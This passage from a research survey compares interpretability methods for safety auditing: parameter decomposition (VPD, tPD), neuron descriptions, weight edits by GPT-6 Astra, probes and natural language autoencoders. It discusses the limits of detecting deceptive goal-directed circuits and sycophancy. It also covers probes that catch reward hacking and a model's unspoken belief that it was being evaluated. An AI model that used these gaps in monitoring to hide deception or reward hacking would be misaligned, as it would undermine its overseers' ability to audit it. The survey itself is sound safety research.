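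### Mechanisms that hardly ever run

VPD misses mechanisms that never run on its training text, and it can also overlook some that do. It trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or about 13 billion tokens. If the model needed a mechanism once in ten million tokens, it would come up about 1,300 times in training. But its average causal importance would be at most one in ten million, a tenth of the threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use, so it would be counted among the roughly 29,000 slots that appear empty. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled only the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents, since the rest were active too rarely for reliable labels.

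The training objective doesn't discourage VPD from representing rare mechanisms. With the published settings, marking a subcomponent as fully necessary on a single token in a batch adds a penalty equivalent to about 0.0003 nats at that token. Leaving out a mechanism that matters there would usually increase the KL divergence by much more. Rare mechanisms are still hard to learn because each example is one token in a batch of 32,768, so the training signal is infrequent and weak.

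An auditor could add text about weapons, cyberattacks or deception to the data used to train the decomposition. This would help with the dangers the auditor has thought of, but a claim that no dangerous mechanism remains also has to cover those the auditor hasn't thought of. Adding text also doesn't solve the problem of backup mechanisms, which VPD can leave out even when they are always active.

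### Mechanisms that run all the time

A commenter on the announcement of VPD was concerned that the method relies on each part mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. The commenter's examples were circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught and for reasoning about how to steer events towards a goal. Such circuits might be active on one token in 10,000 in pretraining, but they would probably be active much more often if they came to drive dangerous behaviour after post-training.

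VPD's developers replied that the method can find parts that the model uses almost constantly, such as the two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens. They conceded that several such circuits in one layer would be hard to separate, but said that separating them should still lower the training loss unless the model always uses them together. They didn't know whether the method would separate them in practice.

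The incentive to separate circuits correctly can be weak when the model needs them on most tokens. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits, and the model needs each one on 99% of tokens, independently of the other. If VPD separates them correctly, the model needs 1.98 parts per token on average. If VPD instead finds two mixtures of the circuits, the model needs both mixtures whenever it needs either circuit, for an average of 1.9998. The correct separation lowers the average by only about 1%. If the model needed each circuit on 1% of tokens, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.0398, so the correct separation would cut the average by about half.

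This could be a serious problem for AI assistants, whose character and aims may influence every answer they give. One possible remedy is to decompose the assistant on a mixture of conversations and ordinary documents, so that the circuits behind its character and aims are needed on some tokens and not on others. This would work only if those circuits are inactive on the documents.

Even perfect separation might leave too many parts to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) presents a method for finding small, interpretable circuits. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. VPD needed 158 subcomponents to account for a closing bracket. If a goal depended on thousands of subcomponents, most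 of which also had harmless functions, an auditor could label every one correctly and still not recognise the goal.

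## How far is this from frontier models, and do simpler methods get there first?

VPD's only full decomposition of a language model covers 28 million weights, and tPD has extracted selected mechanisms from a model with 85 million. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a VPD or tPD decomposition of a larger model. Cao and colleagues have worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but with a different method. Some open models now have more than a trillion parameters, about 36,000 times VPD's figure and 12,000 times tPD's.

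When VPD came out, its developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey described scaling it up as costly and risky, because frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger and offer no ground truth to guide the engineering. Both statements can be true if "ready" means only that no known flaw would make a larger attempt pointless. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest more efficient code, a better adversarial search than their "relatively primitive" one, and a better predictor of causal importance. The current predictor mostly sorts subcomponents into needed and not needed, although they affect the output to varying degrees.

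### What makes a decomposition expensive

VPD trains more parameters than there are weights to decompose. Each subcomponent slot has a read vector and a write vector, which together have 1,536 parameters for an attention matrix in the four-layer model and 3,840 for an MLP matrix. The 38,912 slots therefore have between 60 and 150 million parameters, two to five times the number of weights they describe. VPD also has to train the predictor of causal importance.

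Each training step also runs the model several times. VPD runs it intact, then under random masks, then repeatedly during the adversarial search. Each adjustment in that search takes a forward pass to measure the damage and a backward pass to work out which masks to change.

How fast the total computation grows with model size depends largely on how much text the decomposition needs. VPD used about 13 billion tokens. Running a trillion-parameter model forwards and backwards over that much text would take about 8 × 10²² operations, at six per parameter per token. If the extra passes and vectors multiplied this by 20, the total would be about 3% of the computation needed to train such a model on 10 trillion tokens. But a larger model has more mechanisms that are rarely used, and VPD needs many examples of each one in use. If the text had to grow in proportion to the number of weights, the decomposition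 would take almost a thousand times as much computation as the original training. Only one language model has been fully decomposed, so it's impossible to tell which estimate is closer.

Even the low estimate of the cost holds only if the first attempt works. Researchers know the true mechanisms in a toy network, so they can see at once whether they chose good settings. Without that knowledge, a decomposition of a large model with poor settings might look reasonable, and a developer could spend a lot before discovering the problem.

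Targeting reduces the number of slots a decomposition needs and the number of steps it takes to converge. On Vigouroux and Sharkey's toy network with 100 features, a full decomposition needs at least 100 slots per matrix, while tPD could find three chosen mechanisms with as few as five. tPD also converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500. On the four-layer language model, the CSS decomposition used about 7% as much computation as the full one and reproduced the model's output at least as accurately.

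This is a 14-fold saving, which is small beside a gap of four orders of magnitude. Each training step still runs the whole model, on ordinary text as well as on the target. The saving also applies to one subject at a time, so at the CSS rate, covering 14 subjects would take about as much compute as a full decomposition. Targeting therefore suits a developer who wants to remove one known ability much better than an auditor who wants to know everything the model contains. Vigouroux and Sharkey also hope targeting will make full decompositions easier to develop, because researchers could test settings on small targets first.

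### The case for ordinary neurons

This effort would be unnecessary if a model's existing parts were understandable. MLP neurons also have read and write directions, and they come with the model. Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project that same year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

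Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, has since changed position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay, argues that poor tools and fixable faults in older architectures made neurons look more tangled than they are. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles", Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

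These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron activates strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other topics, including voyages in general and steam engines. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains further meanings that build on it, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The added meanings make sense to someone who knows the history, but a safety researcher who wants to delete a neuron still has to deal with all of them.

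In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations at every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

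AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of the neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

A description with 95% accuracy can still be a poor guide to when a rare neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and its description gives the wrong prediction for 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the description would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with about 5,000 that don't. Such a description is good enough to give an auditor an idea of what the neuron does, but not to replace measuring its activation.

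### More neurons in larger models

The result that few neurons matter came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test removed as many neurons as possible at each token until the model's loss had risen by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, because larger models have many more of them.

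| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The test also makes the original result less striking. Goodfire's researchers left intact one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted this shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the necessary share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though this may not hold for the model Goodfire tested.

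This is consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because a model could need 286,000 neurons at once and each could still have one clear function. But it means an auditor can't realistically read everything a large model does at a token, however good the descriptions are.

Decomposition may produce shorter lists. The four-layer VPD model needs about 205 subcomponents per token, including those in attention, while the smallest Gemma model needs 14,000 neurons. The comparison is very rough, since Gemma is four times larger and much more capable, and VPD's 205 subcomponents raise the loss by about 8%, compared with 2.9% for Gemma's neurons. The number of subcomponents would presumably also grow with model size, possibly as fast as the number of neurons.

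### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the model's activations instead of what activates the neurons. A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still add only one recognisable concept each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This claim is weaker than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to add different concepts at different times, but it may be enough for many safety purposes.

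In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words their outputs promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with labelled examples would therefore probably do better to train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody has collected examples of a harm, which is also when a decomposition would be most useful.

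Adding a neuron's write vector to the activations can also steer a model, and Shone and Dunlap found that this works about as well as steering methods that need training. It also takes little enough compute to try on every neuron. For the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model called itself someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

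These pushes were very large, from half to one and a quarter times the typical length of the whole activation vector, and the effect of a push can change completely with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks at four different strengths. Adding two vectors that each steered towards one task could steer the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so a typical neuron's vector may be more predictable. But the same caution applies to decompositions, because a subcomponent's label describes what it does at its normal strength, and the German edit multiplied a subcomponent by a negative number.

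Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks may not reveal the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

### What neurons leave out

Only the MLPs have neurons, and a third of the weights that VPD decomposed belong to attention. In attention, researchers usually study heads, the units within an attention block that each select which earlier tokens to draw information from. But a model can spread one function over several heads, and each head can contribute to many functions.

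VPD can represent a mechanism that spans several attention heads, because it decomposes the matrices of all the heads in a block together. Suppose a query matrix supplies two numbers to each of two heads. A subcomponent with the write direction (1, 0, 1, 0) sends the same signal to both heads, and VPD can represent this as one part. Studying the heads separately would reveal only half of the mechanism in each. Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders have also tended to struggle with attention, so attention may be where parameter decomposition adds the most.

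Interference between connections would remain a problem even if every neuron had a clear meaning. Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku has many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

Neurons also seem less suited to removing knowledge than to detecting or steering. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent related concepts, so the fact is readable even though it is spread across them. But one neuron can serve several facts, as the "John" neuron does, and an editor can't split it. A decomposition could in principle split it by using several subcomponents whose read directions combine the same neurons in different ways.

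### GPT-6 Astra edits a model's weights

Another alternative is to have a language model decide how to edit the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights using Python, run practice questions and test a limited number of edits. It changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

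| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran into the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the improvement. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space, which its model card warns about. Sean Goedecke objects that Astra fixed this fault and did not make the model better at mathematics. He argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a competent human researcher would have made the same edit by writing some texts that loop and some that don't, finding the difference in the activations, and trimming the weights that contribute to it.

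The numbers support the first half of this objection. Before the edit, the model finished 7% of its answers and got 7.9% right, so nearly every answer it finished may have been correct. Afterwards it finished 66.9% and got 48.1% right, so at most 72% of the finished answers were correct. This drop in accuracy is presumably because the model was now also finishing harder problems. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) also reports a control in which Astra could raise the score of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues themselves accept that the edit removes an obstacle.

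Removing an obstacle is no less of an achievement for safety, because a developer who wants to stop a model from deceiving users also needs to find one unwanted tendency and remove it without retraining. It matters more whether Astra used an ability to read weights that people and existing tools lack.

It seems mostly to have used a known technique. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, written with three other researchers at UC San Diego, shows that the edit is a special case of steering. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction r that represents looping. It then changed the output matrices of two MLPs in a way that amounts to

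W′ = W − rsᵀ

This changes the output by −(s·a)r, where a denotes the neuron activations. It is a rank-one edit with read direction s and write direction r, the same form as the edits that made emoticons look surprised and swapped "np" and "pd", but Astra found it without using decomposition.

ZhiW also found that the edit worked better with r fixed and s trained. This is close to the hybrid that Bushnaq and colleagues proposed, a LoRA with one of its two directions fixed in advance, but ZhiW took the fixed direction from a few invented texts instead of a decomposition. The invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real answers did.

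Astra had some help, because the prompt named looping as a possible problem. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the best attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back. Astra could ask for 50 evaluations, each of which might cover hundreds of questions. The result also seems to depend on luck. Maier points out that each evaluation budget was tried only once, and that the attempt with 25 evaluations reached just 14.1% on MATH-500. Takehi and colleagues didn't compare the edit with simpler remedies for looping, such as different sampling settings.

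Looping is also an unusually visible fault. Astra did much worse at recognising a sycophantic model, one trained to tell users what they want to hear, from its weights alone, failing all four times. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts Astra chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Sycophancy is much closer than looping to the traits safety auditors look for, so raw weights are probably not yet enough for that work, even for a strong model.

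### The options compared by safety task

Other methods are already ahead for monitoring a model as it runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, so it takes very little computation and can work in real time. But building one requires knowing what to look for and collecting examples of it. A component monitor might not need such examples, but it is still untested.

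Researchers have also audited frontier models without parameter decomposition. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of subcomponents. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

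The table compares the main options. The tests differ too much to give a ranking.

| Option | Largest model reached | Setup | Precision | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67 million parameters, 28 million of them decomposed | 400,000 training steps on 13 billion tokens | German destroyed, with significant damage elsewhere only to Italian | A label and example texts for the more active parts |
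| tPD | 85 million, without embeddings | About 7% of VPD's computation for CSS, repeated for each target | "np" or "pd" erased with a KL divergence below 0.01 elsewhere | The parts used for the target |
| Neurons | Trillions in Cammarata's audits, 35 billion in Goodfire's tests | No training, but agents have to write the descriptions | Steering on a par with trained methods, detection usually below trained classifiers | A description of each MLP neuron, nothing for attention |
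| Direct editing by Astra | 0.8 billion | 20 hours, practice questions and up to 50 evaluations | Large gains on all three benchmarks, one run per budget | The looping direction and a log of how Astra found it |
| Natural language autoencoders | Claude Opus 4.6 | Training two copies of the target model | Better than other tools on an auditing benchmark, but no edits | Plain sentences that may be wrong |

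The largest laboratories seem to be choosing methods that work now. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team says it used to aim mainly to understand models completely by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. One reason is urgency, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading what a model writes may catch less than it used to. The team moved away from decomposition in general, which it had mostly done with activations, and the decision reflects its near-term needs more than any finding that weight components don't work.

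Goodfire has now also published an argument for studying neurons. In it, Tigges and colleagues say that learned features require researchers to transform a model before studying it. This objection also applies to VPD.

Decomposition's strongest remaining claim is in precise removal. Probes and natural language autoencoders don't change the model, and neuron pruning damaged performance on general text much more than tPD did when it erased "np", though pruning had a far harder target. The nearest competitors are PISCES, which has erased concepts from a model with 8 billion parameters, and edits like Astra's, which need only a contrast between two sets of texts. Both are available for models roughly ten to a hundred times larger than any that tPD has reached. To justify the extra effort, a decomposition would have to remove more of the unwanted ability or do less damage to related ones. No experiment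 has yet compared these methods on the same model.
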